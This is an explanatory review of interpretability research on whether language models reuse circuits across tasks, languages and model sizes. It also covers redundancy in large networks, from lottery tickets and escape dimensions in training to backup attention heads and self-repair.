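They then measured two properties. The first is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. Li and Subramani call this reuse, but it concerns examples of one task, so "recurrence" is a clearer name here. The other is the specificity gap. If $D_{AB}$ is the drop in accuracy on task A after ablating task B's circuit, the gap for A is

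$$D_{AA} - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B\neq A} D_{AB}$$

For example, if removing addition's own circuit lowers performance on addition by 60 percentage points, and removing each of the other circuits lowers it by an average of 58, addition's gap is 2 points.

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median recurrence | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
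| Average specificity gap, in points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

At the level of components, a task's circuit recurs across examples, but removing another task's circuit harms performance about as much as removing the task's own. At the level of neurons, removing the task's own does much more harm than removing another task's, but few of those neurons recur across examples. The results were similar when Li and Subramani replaced activations with their averages instead of zeros.

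They also separated the components that two tasks shared from those that only one of them used. Removing the shared components caused the largest drop in accuracy on every task except addition. Removing the components exclusive to one task usually harmed other tasks at least as much as that task. Addition was again the exception, as removing its exclusive components reduced its accuracy by 95% and accuracy on the other tasks by an average of 25%.

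I think the component result is weaker evidence of sharing than it looks, because the ablations remove so much of each model. In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuit for addition includes all 28 MLP blocks, and the model would be able to do few tasks without them. Li and Subramani compare each circuit with a random set of other components of the same types, but the addition circuit leaves no other MLP blocks to choose from. Smaller circuits reduce the problem. With 5% of components, most circuits were still unspecific, but with 1% the addition circuit was specific in most models.

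The low recurrence of neurons is also ambiguous, because a circuit can apply the same rule every time while different neurons carry the names or numbers it is applied to. Li and Subramani found signs of this when they repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B using features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes activations as combinations of a few directions from a large dictionary. These features gave much the same results as neurons. On the John-and-Mary task, removing the 256 features that recurred in at least half of the examples left accuracy at 100%, but removing each example's own highest-scoring features made the correct name more than 100,000 times less probable. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name change with the example.

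### Shared infrastructure or a shared algorithm

The component circuits for addition and science questions overlap heavily, even though the tasks have little in common. The most likely explanation is that both depend on components that almost any task needs, such as MLP blocks that turn tokens into useful representations or supply stored knowledge. Damage to these blocks would hurt performance on both tasks even if the model solved them in different ways.

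In Llama-3.2-3B, all six EAP-IG circuits shared 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One head sent 76% of its attention from the last token to the marker at the start of the text, whatever the task. Another sent 74% to the body of the prompt, concentrating on digits in addition problems, on "true" and "false" in Boolean logic, and on names in the John-and-Mary sentences. The second head is a better candidate for meaningful reuse because it may find the relevant content for several tasks, but attention patterns alone do not show what it does with that content.

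A shared MLP block can also contain separate computations. Each block in Gemma 2 2B has 9,216 neurons, so two tasks could use the same block without using any of the same neurons. The neuron circuits for the two sets of science questions overlapped by 0.35 to 0.56, but no other pair of tasks in any model had a neuron overlap above 0.19.

Some earlier work treats shared components as evidence of a shared algorithm. For example, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that two tasks have 78% of their attention heads in common. Li and Subramani point out that without an unrelated task for comparison, it is unclear whether those heads perform a step particular to the two tasks or something every task needs.

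General-purpose components count as reuse if they perform the same function in each task. They could reduce the training needed for fine-tuning, because the model would not have to learn them again for a new task. But their use in both tasks is not evidence that the model has a single addition circuit for prices and dates.

### When the method matters more than the task

EAP-IG and RelP often select different components. For the same task in the same model, their circuits overlapped by an average of 0.23. The circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 when EAP-IG found both. At this level, the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

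The gap between these figures suggests that much of the 0.56 reflects what EAP-IG tends to select. In Gemma, it selected more MLP blocks than RelP did, and more components from early layers. Overlaps found with different methods therefore cannot be compared directly. For neurons the order is reversed, with an agreement of 0.16 between the two methods on the same task and almost no overlap between most pairs of tasks.

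Low overlap is just as hard to interpret. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found one circuit for the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 and then searched for another, with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, an overlap of 4.1%. Random circuits of those sizes would share about 46. Each circuit produced the right name every time when run with every other edge set to zero. If these circuits had come from two different tasks, a researcher might have concluded that the tasks had nothing in common.

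GPT-2 does not necessarily run two independent copies of the circuit in normal operation. Removing the first circuit left more than 90% of the second one's edges in place, but accuracy fell to 46%, about the same as guessing between the two names. The 96 shared edges may be essential, or the second circuit may work only when the rest of the network is inactive. Chen and colleagues believe that both circuits are normally active, but the drop in accuracy makes it hard to treat them as interchangeable backups.

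In their study, ablating one edge at a time would also have made three important edges look unimportant. Together, these edges could solve 86.7% of the examples. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%.

### Different inputs within one task

Bayat Makou and colleagues examined whether circuits that look different do different things. Their main task was to continue a repeated sequence of unrelated words, which an induction head can do. They divided the words into four bands by how often the words appear in the training data, and added a fifth condition that mixed all four bands. They extracted three circuits for each condition in each of five Pythia models, which ranged from 70 million to 1.4 billion weights.

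Circuits for different bands had somewhat different edges. In the largest model they overlapped by an average of 0.37, only slightly less than the 0.39 overlap between circuits extracted from two samples of the same band. Most of the apparent difference therefore came from the instability of the search.

The researchers next tested whether the edges found for only one band were specialised for it. They added these edges to those common to all conditions and measured the gain in accuracy. The gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the band where they had found the edges. In models with more than 70 million weights, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. A smaller replication on subject–verb agreement also showed broad transfer between circuits with different edges.

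Transfer was sometimes stronger in one direction than the other. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words reached 92% accuracy on common ones, while circuits for common words reached only 72% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the circuits for rarer words being larger. The asymmetry did not appear for subject–verb agreement.

These tests can detect separate mechanisms, at least in small networks where the separation is clear. The evidence comes from small transformers trained on a task with two rules. A token at the start indicated whether to copy an answer from the prompt or recall it from a memorised table. In six networks, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and recall on MLP blocks. Repeated extractions for the same rule overlapped by 0.79, while circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21, against 0.14 expected from their sizes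 alone. Adding edges specific to one rule did not help on the other.

Rai and colleagues varied the prompts in other ways and reached a different conclusion. They made 32 variants of four tasks by changing the syntax, subject matter or complexity of the prompts, and tested whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another. Of the 136 pairs they compared across three models, both circuits transferred in 43, only one did in 86, and neither did in seven. For example, in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit for retrieving the first object in a list scored 0.93 on that position but only 0.27 on the eighth.

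The seven cases where transfer failed in both directions are the best evidence that one task can involve several mechanisms, because a one-way transfer might only mean that one circuit contains the other. Sequence completion, the task closest to the copying task used by Bayat Makou and colleagues, transferred both ways in all nine pairs.

The two studies are compatible, since replacing common words with rare ones leaves the required steps the same, while moving an object to the end of a list or adding a third person to a sentence may change them. Both also show that little can be learned from overlap alone. In the study by Rai and colleagues, the median edge overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.45 for pairs that did not transfer.

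### What a convincing demonstration needs

To show that a model adds prices and dates with the same circuit, a study would need at least the following.

1. **An overlap with proper baselines.** The same method has to find both circuits, several times each. The overlap between tasks should be well above that of random circuits with the same mix of unit types, and close to the overlap between repeated extractions for one task.
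2. **Transfer in both directions.** Each circuit should do nearly as well on the other task as that task's own circuit does, with only the selected edges intact. If just one direction works, the larger circuit may contain an extra mechanism.
3. **Selective damage.** Removing the shared part should harm prices and dates much more than it harms tasks that involve no addition, and more than removing a comparable set of other units does.
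4. **The same intermediate result.** An activation that represents a sum in one task should have the predicted effect when the researcher copies it into the other.

The last requirement is the hardest to meet. Bayat Makou and colleagues copied the residual stream at the final token from a prompt in one frequency band to a prompt in another. In models with more than 70 million weights, the output matched the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. But the copying worked best in late layers, where the stream may already contain the finished answer. Two different computations could pass this test if their answers were represented in the same format.

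A better test would copy an intermediate result that the network still has to use. Suppose a model must add prices of 20 and 11 and then subtract a discount of 5, for a correct answer of 26. The researcher takes the shared component's activation from a date problem in which the model adds 17 and 25, and copies it into the price problem. If the component carries the sum in both tasks, the answer should change to 37, because the model now subtracts 5 from 42. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the model might use one adder but represent its inputs and outputs differently for prices and dates.

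## How much is shared across tasks, languages and model sizes

Circuit studies of language models have compared many pairs of tasks, from two versions of the same sum to tasks with nothing obvious in common. These comparisons are relevant to the second and third claims, that one network uses the same mechanism for several tasks and that this sharing grows with model size and the breadth of the training data.

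### Two copying tasks in GPT-2 Medium

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) is an early and detailed comparison of two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, a language model from 2019. The first, indirect object identification, is the John-and-Mary task. In the second, Coloured Objects, the prompt might describe a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then ask for the colour of the pencil. The prompts look very different, but both tasks require the model to pick one item from a short list in the text and copy it.

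Merullo and colleagues used path patching to trace each circuit backwards from the output. Path patching is a form of activation patching in which a change can reach only chosen later components. The John-and-Mary circuit has three steps.

1. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that "John" appears twice.
2. Inhibition heads turn this into a signal to avoid John.
3. Mover heads attend to the remaining name, Mary, and copy it to the output.

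One more head, the negative mover, lowers John's score directly.

The Coloured Objects circuit starts and ends in the same way as the names circuit. Its first heads detect that "pencil" appears twice, and its mover heads copy a colour. In between, content-gatherer heads bring information about the question to the final token, so the mover heads receive a signal about which tokens to attend to instead of which to ignore. The two circuits contain 32 distinct heads and share 25 of them (78%). Of the other seven, the three inhibition heads and the negative mover are only in the names circuit, and three content gatherers are only in the colours circuit.

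GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three colours, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active in this task too, but they spread their attention over all the colours. If the two tasks share a mechanism, correcting these heads' attention should guide the mover heads as it does with names. Merullo and colleagues forced the inhibition heads and the negative mover to attend to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. Changing the inhibition heads alone raised it to 81.5%. The mover heads then paid less attention to the wrong colours, and their contribution to the output roughly tripled.

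The researchers supplied the information about which colours were wrong, so the gain in accuracy is weaker evidence than the change in the mover heads. That change shows that the connection from inhibition heads to mover heads works for colours as well as names, even though the model gets little benefit from it in the colours task. Merullo and colleagues suspect that the information about which object the question concerns arrives too late. The content gatherers are in layers 11 to 13 and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13, so a feature's position in the network may prevent reuse here.

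Two tasks that both copy from a list are more likely than most to share parts of a circuit. By contrast, Merullo and colleagues point out that the circuits for greater-than comparisons and for the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 Small share essentially no heads.

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, tested two tasks with less in common on the surface. They gave Pythia-410M prompts made mostly of repeated symbols and selected eight attention heads through which the balance of symbols affected the model's preference between "yes" and "no". They then ablated these heads while the model read sixteen short reports, some implying that an item was open and others that it was closed, and answered whether one state had more support. Mean accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 when they ablated random heads from the same layers.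 The effect is modest, and since both tasks end in "yes" or "no", some of these heads may help to choose between those two words rather than weigh evidence.

### The same sum in digits and in words

Language models are much less reliable at working out "forty-four plus twenty-two" than 44 + 22, although a person who can do the second can also do the first. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's success with words depends on reusing its circuit for digits. They gave 13 models, with between 0.6 and 32 billion weights, 2,000 additions and subtractions in four formats.

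For each format, they looked for the MLP neurons that make the answer depend on whether the signs are pluses or minuses, and kept the top 1%. They scored neurons by their effect on the answers the model actually gave, right or wrong. Scoring against the correct answers would have picked out neurons that favour the right answer even in a model that rarely gives it.

| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the numeric circuit | Correlation between overlap and accuracy across models |
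|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

Two random sets of 1% of the neurons would have a Jaccard overlap of about 0.005, so even the Italian circuit shares far more neurons with the numeric circuit than expected by chance. But the English circuit's overlap of 0.145 means that only about a quarter of its neurons are also in the numeric circuit.

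The correlation of 0.75 for English is uncertain because it is based on 13 models, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.34 to 0.92. The correlation also doesn't show that overlap causes higher accuracy, since a generally stronger model might have more of both.

Comparisons within a single model avoid this second problem. In 12 of the 13 models, the numeric circuit contributed more to the English problems the model solved than to those it got wrong. Answers were nearly always wrong when the circuit contributed little and more likely to be right when it contributed a lot, although many were still wrong even then. Patching the circuit's neurons confirmed the link. De Varda and colleagues cannot yet explain the link, and they have not identified the algorithm the neurons carry out.

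*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* reports clearer sharing on easier problems, such as "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three". In Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, the circuits for the two forms overlapped relatively strongly and behaved alike when applied to other tasks. Llama-3.1-8B solved 96% of these problems in digits and 85% in words, so clearer sharing again coincides with better performance on the verbal form. The overlaps in the two studies are not directly comparable, because one study counted edges and the other counted neurons.

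As a control, the same paper gave the models the same expressions but asked them to spell them out instead of calculating the answer. The models used a noticeably different circuit for this task, so the circuit depends on what the model has to do with the input as well as on the input itself. That seems to conflict with *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, where sharing depended mostly on whether two functions had the same inputs and outputs. The difference may come from the architecture, since a language model processes every task through the same tokens and residual stream, while some of the functions in the earlier study had their own inputs and outputs.

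### Addition in a journal citation

Language models can also do arithmetic when the text contains no explicit sum. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model Anthropic released in 2024. They trained a second network to imitate the model's MLP blocks using 30 million features, many of which people can interpret. For a given prompt, they traced how these features affect one another and the output, then tested their findings by changing the features in the original model.

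To add 36 and 59, the model uses two routes in parallel and combines their results to get 95. The first estimates that the sum is near 92. The second works out the last digit, using a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 and that promotes answers ending in 5.

The same feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was active in a list of astronomical observation times, a table of business costs and the references of an academic text. One reference cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the model had to predict the year. The year is the volume number plus 1959, the year before the journal was founded, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

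This comes close to the test proposed earlier for prices and dates, because changing one intermediate step had the expected effect in a very different task. Four other features from ordinary addition also took part. The features that recognise the journal and represent when it began are specific to citations, so the model seems to combine a reusable adding mechanism with the kind of adapter described earlier. This is also evidence that a language model doesn't need a separate adding mechanism for every context.

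The model can also use the result of an addition without outputting it. For (4 + 5) * 3, the features for 4 + 5 promote the answer "9" but also feed into features that carry out the multiplication. Other features, which respond to the type of expression, help determine which effect is stronger.

The citation example shows that such reuse occurs, but it remains unclear how common it is. Lindsey and colleagues found the example by looking through texts in which the addition feature was active, and they say their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried.

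### Where the sharing stops

*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* found that circuits for language tasks worked fairly well on one another's tasks but poorly on arithmetic, and that arithmetic circuits worked poorly on the language tasks. The language tasks were subject–verb agreement, pronouns that match a person's gender, and category words, such as completing "Roses, and other" with "flowers". The same broad division appeared in all five models and at different circuit sizes.

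One experiment used a pair of tasks designed to make circuit sharing as likely as possible. In the first, the model had to say which part of "6 + 2 * 5" to calculate first. In the second, it had to find the main word of the smallest phrase in a sentence such as "many students study". Both tasks involve working out which parts of an expression belong together, but neither task's circuit could do the other task.

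This failure may be weaker evidence against shared parsing than it seems, because the circuit for ordinary calculation did not fully solve the arithmetic parsing task either. This suggests that the models may solve short sums without parsing them first. If so, there might be no general arithmetic parser for language to share.

*Weight Patching* (2026) compared six instruction-following tasks in models from the Llama family. The tasks shared a sequence of stages, but their most important attention heads and neurons were mostly different.

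Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, found an intermediate case. They looked for attention heads whose output, translated into words, describes the task. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has to name a country's capital, for example, one such head produces words like "cities". The researchers identified these heads for 17 simple tasks, using prompts that either described the task in words or gave examples, such as "Korea: Seoul; Japan:".

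On average, 73% of a task's heads were the same for both kinds of prompt. Similar tasks, such as recalling different facts, also shared many of these heads, while unrelated tasks, such as translation, often used different ones. The head that produced "cities" for capitals produced "companies" when the model had to name a product's manufacturer, so it seems to perform the same kind of function with different content.

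To check whether the content matters, Yang and colleagues averaged the heads' activations over many prompts for one task and copied the averages into a prompt that contained only a country's name. Activations from descriptions and from examples had similar effects on the model's ability to name the capital. Activations from a related task, naming the currency, did not have this effect. This is stronger evidence than the 73%, because a head counted as a task head if just one of its top ten words described the task on as few as 10% of the prompts.

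Whether broad training produces "generic" circuits depends on what "generic" means. If it means that almost every task uses the circuit, the best candidates are the MLP blocks that Li and Subramani found in all six task circuits, but we learn little from them about how the model solves any particular task. The circuits that do seem to solve something are generic in a narrower sense. Each performs one operation, such as copying an item from a list or adding two digits, and works with different words, formats and subjects. Broad training does produce generic circuits in this narrower sense, but a new task can benefit from one only if it needs the same operation.

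### One circuit for several languages

Languages are a good test of this narrower sense, because the same operation can appear in completely different words. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In each language, features for smallness and for opposites led to a feature for largeness, and features that track the prompt's language selected the right word. Of the 27 features in the parts of the circuit that they considered multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages, but only ten were important enough to appear in the simplified diagrams for all three.

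The researchers then replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt. The model produced a synonym of "small" in whichever language the prompt used. This is good evidence that the languages share the operation as well as the concept, although the researchers had to make the new features six times as active as normal. English also has a special role, since many of the shared features promote English words more directly than words in other languages.

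Some languages require a grammatical operation that others lack. In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) used this difference to find out when a model uses the same circuit for different languages. They studied how six models choose the form of a verb to match its subject, as in "I speak" and "he speaks", in 29 languages. In each language, they patched one attention head at a time and recorded how far this restored the right form. They then compared the resulting maps of important heads between languages within each model.

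In 24 of the languages, the verb changed with its subject in the cases the researchers tested. The maps for these languages had an average correlation of 0.59. The verb stayed the same in Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish, so the researchers needed a looser measure to include them. By that measure, the maps for these four languages were much less similar to those of the other 24.

English falls in between because most of its present-tense verbs change only after "he", "she" or "it". In all six models, the English map was closer to those of the 24 languages when the verb had to change than when it didn't. Sharing therefore seems to depend on whether the sentence requires the operation. A fixed similarity between languages could not explain the difference, because both cases are in English.

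When two languages shared an important head, it also attended to similar parts of the prompt in both, with an average similarity of 0.93. However, Gidi and colleagues divided each prompt into only three parts (the pronoun, the basic form of the verb and everything else), so heads with different functions could still score highly. The prompts were also explicit requests to conjugate a verb, and the models may handle ordinary sentences differently.

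### Do larger models share more?

The clearest evidence that larger models share more features across languages comes from Anthropic's comparison of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a smaller model. Lindsey and colleagues took paragraphs on many topics and their translations, and measured the features active in both versions as a share of those active in either. This share was highest in the middle layers. It was also higher in the larger model, especially between Chinese and either English or French. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), reports that the larger model's proportion of shared features was more than twice the smaller one's.

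Two models are too few to establish a trend. Each model also needs its own set of features, so some of the difference could come from how well the method describes each model. The experiments with opposites and synonyms tested a circuit, but this comparison only counts active features. The larger model might represent more concepts in the same way across languages without sharing more circuits across them.

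In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) also found more overlap in larger models. They studied three models from one family, which had learned during pretraining to switch from English to French after one phrase and to German after another. For each switch, they identified the ten attention heads that mattered most. The overlap between the French and German sets was 0.18 in the model with 1 billion weights, 0.33 with 8 billion and 0.43 with 24 billion.

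The two languages therefore had three, five and six of their ten heads in common. A difference of three heads between single models is weak evidence, especially because the French results for the smallest model were noisy. Lasnier and colleagues also identified the heads that represent the output language in ordinary text. These heads overlapped substantially between languages at all three sizes, but the researchers do not report a similar rise with size.

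Gidi and colleagues repeated their verb experiment with 12 models from five families, including five BLOOM models ranging from 560 million to 7.1 billion weights. In some families, the maps for different languages became more similar as the models got larger, while in others the similarity levelled off or changed only slightly. Higher accuracy on the verbs did not reliably go with greater similarity.

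Overlap between different tasks in one language shows even less sign of growing with model size. *Weight Patching* found limited overlap between its six instruction-following tasks in Llama models with 3, 8 and 13 billion weights. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, the overlap in edges fell in the larger models. The third claim therefore has some support from comparisons across languages but very little from comparisons across tasks.

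### Separating size from data

Larger models have usually also trained on more or different data, so we cannot tell from most of these comparisons whether size or data increased sharing. In the Llama comparison, the largest model, Llama-2-13B, belongs to an older generation and trained on much less text than Llama-3.1-8B. If more weights and more data both increase sharing, the two effects could cancel out here.

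The Pythia models avoid this problem because all sizes were trained on the same data. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* used them in 2024 to follow the circuits for four tasks, including the John-and-Mary task and greater-than comparisons. Models with between 160 million and 2.8 billion weights solved the John-and-Mary task in much the same way, though the smallest did not use duplicate-token heads. The important kinds of head also appeared after similar amounts of training, whatever the model's size.

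Individual heads were less stable than the method. In the model with 160 million weights, one mover head formed after about 4 billion tokens and stopped copying names at about 30 billion. Other heads took over such roles, and the model kept doing the task. To check that the method had stayed the same, the researchers measured how much of the model's performance depended on each step of the circuit. The shares were generally above 50% and did not change sharply when heads changed roles.

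These results concern one task at a time, so they don't show whether sharing between tasks grows with model size. Circuits in larger models also tended to contain more components, with correlations between model size and circuit size of 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task. This further complicates measuring sharing, because overlap depends on circuit size and could change with model size even if the tasks share exactly the same steps.

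Sharing can also change during training, even when model size is fixed. Gidi and colleagues examined a BLOOM model with 1.7 billion weights at eight points between 1,000 and 300,000 training steps. The maps of important heads for different languages tended to become more similar as training went on. Some pairs of languages converged early and then levelled off, while others converged gradually.

Li and Subramani found the opposite trend in OLMo-2-1B for recurrence, which is how consistent a circuit is across examples of one task. Recurrence peaked within the first 32 billion tokens of pretraining and then declined. More training can therefore make circuits for different languages more alike without making the circuit for a single task more consistent across examples.

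Neither experiment tests the effect of broader data, because a model that trains for longer on the same mixture sees more text but not necessarily more kinds of text. To separate the effects of model size and data breadth, researchers would need to train models of several sizes on the same data, and models of one size on data with different numbers of languages or tasks. They could then test in each model whether a circuit from one task works on another.

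## What redundancy means in a large network

The fourth claim, that large networks have spare capacity, conflates at least four kinds of redundancy. A network can have one kind without the others, so it matters which kind an experiment measured.

| Kind | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus weights | The network has more weights than it needs to fit its training data exactly | See whether it can fit the data exactly, then try smaller networks |
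| Prunable weights | The trained network works about as well without many of its weights | Delete weights and measure performance |
| Backup circuits | One part of the network makes up for the loss of another | Ablate one part, see whether another contributes more, then block that increase |
| Interchangeable settings | Many settings of the weights compute the same function | Change the weights and check that no output changes |

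A model can have surplus weights without being redundant in the other senses. For example, a very small model might multiply each of ten inputs by its own weight and add the results. In its only training example, every input is 1 and the answer is 10, and training has set every weight to 1. A single weight of 10, with the others at 0, would also fit the example, so the model has more weights than it needs. But deleting any weight changes the answer to 9, nothing makes up for the loss, and any other setting of the weights computes a different function.

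A similar model might have two inputs and a thousand noisy training examples in which the second input doesn't affect the answer. Training leaves the second weight close to zero, so we can prune it. But the model has no surplus weights, because two weights cannot fit a thousand noisy answers exactly.

Interchangeable settings are the easiest kind of redundancy to find. A network may need all four neurons in its hidden layer, but we can arrange them in 24 different orders without changing what the network computes. Every network with a hidden layer has this kind of redundancy, so it is little evidence of spare capacity. A network can also have backup circuits without having prunable or surplus weights. For example, in a network too small to fit its data exactly, one attention head might be able to take over from another but also have an essential job of its own, so the network would still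 need it.

### Pruning and lottery tickets

Before 2018, researchers could delete more than 90% of the weights in some trained networks without harming accuracy. But when they trained the remaining small network from scratch, it usually did worse, as if training needed the extra weights. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found a procedure that could avoid this loss of accuracy.

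1. Give a network random weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Delete a share of the weights, starting with those closest to zero.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their saved values and train again.

Repeating the last three steps and deleting about 20% of the remaining weights each time gave the best results. One of their networks, with 266,000 weights, recognised handwritten digits. With 21% of the weights left, its error on held-out digits reached its lowest point 38% earlier in training than the full network's. With 3.6% left, fewer than 10,000 weights, it still matched the full network.

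When Frankle and Carbin kept the same 21% of connections but replaced their saved starting values with new random ones, the network took about 2.5 times as long to train and was half a percentage point less accurate. They called a subnetwork with the right starting values a winning ticket. The lottery ticket hypothesis is that a large network with random weights contains a subnetwork that can match the full network's accuracy when trained alone for at most the same number of steps.

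Later work supports this with some qualifications. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) found that in larger networks the procedure works only if the surviving weights return to their values from early in training, rather than to their original random values. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) concludes that the hypothesis broadly holds but that nobody has a practical way to find the tickets before training. Mathematicians have also proved versions of the hypothesis, but *A universal compression theory for lottery ticket hypothesis and neural scaling laws* (2025) points out that these proofs usually don't show that the small network would learn as the large one does.

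Frankle and Carbin also made a stronger claim, which they called an "untested conjecture", that gradient descent finds and trains a well-initialised subnetwork inside the large network, and that large networks are easier to train because they contain more candidates. People often cite the evidence for the hypothesis as if it supported this conjecture, but the hypothesis is about what a small network can do by itself, not why the large one succeeds.

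In *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, johnswentworth (2021) objected that a ticket is not a ready-made circuit, using dog detection as his example. Before pruning, the ticket's neurons receive signals from the whole network and do not respond to dogs, so nothing makes gradient descent favour them. Deleting the other connections changes what the neurons compute. In his thought experiment, every pair of neurons has connections of many strengths. Careful deletion could then produce any circuit, so it would be odd to say that the network already contained a dog detector.

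### More tickets or more ways out

Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner (2026), in *The Puzzling Success of Overparameterization*, accept the hypothesis but reject the conjecture that large networks succeed because they contain winning tickets. If the conjecture were true, a network containing a winning ticket should always succeed. They tested this with small networks trained to imitate another network with four hidden neurons. They collected starting weights from which a four-neuron network learned the task perfectly, then added one more neuron with random weights. The five-neuron network succeeded in only about 65% of runs.

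They also tested winning tickets from one of Frankle and Carbin's image networks. They restored some of the deleted connections, choosing starting values that opposed the ticket's first step of learning as strongly as possible. When they then trained the network normally, its accuracy fell. A ticket can therefore fail because of the weights around it, which training has to keep from interfering.

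The conjecture also predicts how quickly failures should become rarer as networks grow. Suppose a four-neuron network fails with probability $p_0$. A network with $m$ hidden neurons contains $\binom{m}{4}$ groups of four, and if each were an independent ticket, the probability of failure would be at most

$$p_0^{\binom{m}{4}}$$

With $p_0 = 0.9$, for instance, a network with eight neurons would contain 70 tickets and fail less than once in a thousand runs. In the experiments, wider networks failed less often, but the improvement was far slower than this formula predicts. The tickets are not independent, because they share neurons and every neuron affects the error from which the others learn. Counting only tickets with no neurons in common, or treating each neuron as a ticket, predicts a much slower improvement. The measured failure rates lay between these two predictions, so a looser version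 of the lottery idea might still hold.

Martinelli and colleagues explain the benefit of extra weights differently. A small network can get stuck at a local minimum, where every small change to its weights increases the error even though better settings exist elsewhere. Suppose one of its neurons has incoming weights $w$ and outgoing weight $v$. We can replace it with two copies that share the outgoing weight:

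$$v\,\sigma(w\cdot x) = \gamma v\,\sigma(w\cdot x) + (1-\gamma)v\,\sigma(w\cdot x)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the function that the neuron applies to its input. The larger network computes the same thing for every value of $\gamma$. But the two copies can now diverge, and some of these changes reduce the error. Training can therefore leave the former local minimum along new directions, which Martinelli and colleagues call escape dimensions.

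In their illustration, a network with three hidden neurons got stuck while learning to imitate one with four. They went back to the same starting weights, split one neuron into two nearly identical copies and trained again. Progress slowed at about the error where the smaller network had stopped, but then the copies separated and the network learned the task. The underlying theorems, from 2000, cover networks with one hidden layer and one output, and later work extended them to deeper networks. The theorems do not guarantee an escape, because some of the new regions are so flat that training slows or stops there.

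On this account, surplus weights help during training, and the network may not need them afterwards. That fits the success of pruning, but it doesn't mean that the leftover weights contain circuits for new tasks. Escape dimensions might also help fine-tuning, although Martinelli and colleagues address only whether training succeeds, not how well its solutions generalise. The copies aren't backups for each other. If each carries half of the outgoing weight, deleting one halves their joint contribution.

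### Heads that take over from other heads

The best-known backup circuit is in GPT-2 Small, which completes the John-and-Mary sentence mainly with three mover heads. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ablated all three. Mary's lead over John fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight other heads increased their direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. When they also held these eight heads at their normal outputs, the lead fell by a further 0.57. Researchers call it self-repair when the rest of a network partly makes up for an ablation.

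An ordinary ablation can miss a backup head that does nothing until the mover heads fail. Gong and colleagues therefore measured each head's effect twice, once with the mover heads present and once without them, and scored the head by the increase:

$$\text{score} = E_{\text{movers removed}} - E_{\text{movers present}}$$

$E$ measures how much ablating a head changes the model's output. A known backup head scored higher than another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads, chosen to cause similar damage, did not reveal the same backups. Across several kinds of circuit in GPT-2 Small, the score still tended to rise with the amount of repair a head carried out, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

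### Backups or brakes

An ablation can also have little effect when there is no backup. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) illustrates this with a toy model whose output is $y = x + f$, where $x is the ablated part and $f$ is a later part that responds to it.

| | Normal operation | After setting $x$ to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Backup | $x=3,\ f=0,\ y=3$ | $f=3,\ y=3$ |
| Erasure | $x=3,\ f=-3,\ y=0$ | $f=0,\ y=0$ |

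The ablation leaves $y$ unchanged in both cases, but only the first has a spare part. In the second, the later part had been cancelling the signal and stopped once the signal was gone.

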